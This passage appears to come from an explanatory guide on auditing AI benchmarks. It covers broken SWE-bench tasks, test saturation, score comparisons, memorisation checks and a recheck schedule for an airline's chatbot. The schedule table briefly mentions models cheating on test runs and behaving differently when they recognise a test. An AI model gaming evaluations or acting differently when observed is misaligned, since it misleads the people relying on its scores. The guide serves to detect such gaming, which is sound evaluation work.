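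OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Reviewing a random sample of those would give an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

If 30% of tasks are broken, as that estimate suggests, a model that passed every sound task would score only 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the instructions left out. An auditor should therefore look at tasks that every model passes, tasks that every model fails, and tasks where a weak model beats a strong one, but should use a random sample to get a fair estimate of the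 overall fault rate.

After repairing or removing faulty tasks, the team has to rescore the older models as well. Otherwise the new model gets credit for an easier or fairer test.

### Replacing and retiring tests

Even a sound test eventually saturates. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

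When models score near the top of a test, very few items separate them. If one model passes 98 of 100 items and another passes 96, their results can differ on at most six items. Suppose they differ on all six, with the first model passing four that the second fails and the second passing two that the first fails. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. A few faulty items could also decide the ranking.

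New items restore the spread in scores, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the team runs both the old and new models on both versions of the test. Suppose last year's model scored 90% on the old test and a new model scores 75% on its replacement. If last year's model scores 60% on the replacement, the new model is better on that test, even though its score is lower than 90%.

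Some of the new items should stay private. Half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and all come from public projects that are probably in models' training data. A team can check for memorisation by writing private items as similar as possible to the public ones and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the public set, it may have memorised the answers, though the private items could also be harder than intended. Private items gradually lose value too, as engineers tune products on the results, so the team needs a supply of unused ones.

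Human baselines also need updating as professionals take up AI, and they need tasks long enough to challenge the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest estimate was beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. One 270-hour task would take a professional nearly seven working weeks, and a baseline needs several people on many tasks. For tasks that long, it may be more practical to compare models with each other and have experts inspect a few complete projects.

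A team should stop using a retired test's score to choose between good models, but the test can still catch regressions. If a new chatbot fails refund questions that every version has passed for a year, something has gone wrong.

### What to recheck when a new model arrives

The airline could follow this schedule each time it considers a new model. The sample sizes are starting points and should be larger when a mistake would have serious consequences.

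| When | What to recheck | What to do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Have a person or program complete every task, and confirm that the agent can reach only the systems it needs | Repair the task or remove it |
| Day 1 | Run the old and new models on the same items with the same tools and limits | Rerun both if anything differed |
| Days 1–3 | Read 20 to 30 random runs in full, including passes | Add new questions to the automatic search |
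| Week 1 | Search every run, confirm the hits, and sample the runs not flagged | Report the score with cheating counted as failure, and give the cheating rate |
| Week 1 | Have people label a fresh random sample of the new model's outputs, with their own labels hidden from the judge | Recalculate the judge's correction |
| Week 1 | Count runs in which the model mentions a test, and compare its conduct in the others | Treat a clean safety result as weak evidence |
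| Before release | Compare the model with staff as they work now, then try it on a small share of customers | Delay the release or narrow what the agent may do |
| Every three months | Audit a random sample of items and those that all models pass or fail | Rescore every model, add private items, and retire saturated tests |

The second row matters because the software around a model can change its score as much as a new version does. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with custom agent software. If the airline changes the model and the software together, it should also test the old model with the new software, or it won't know which change helped.
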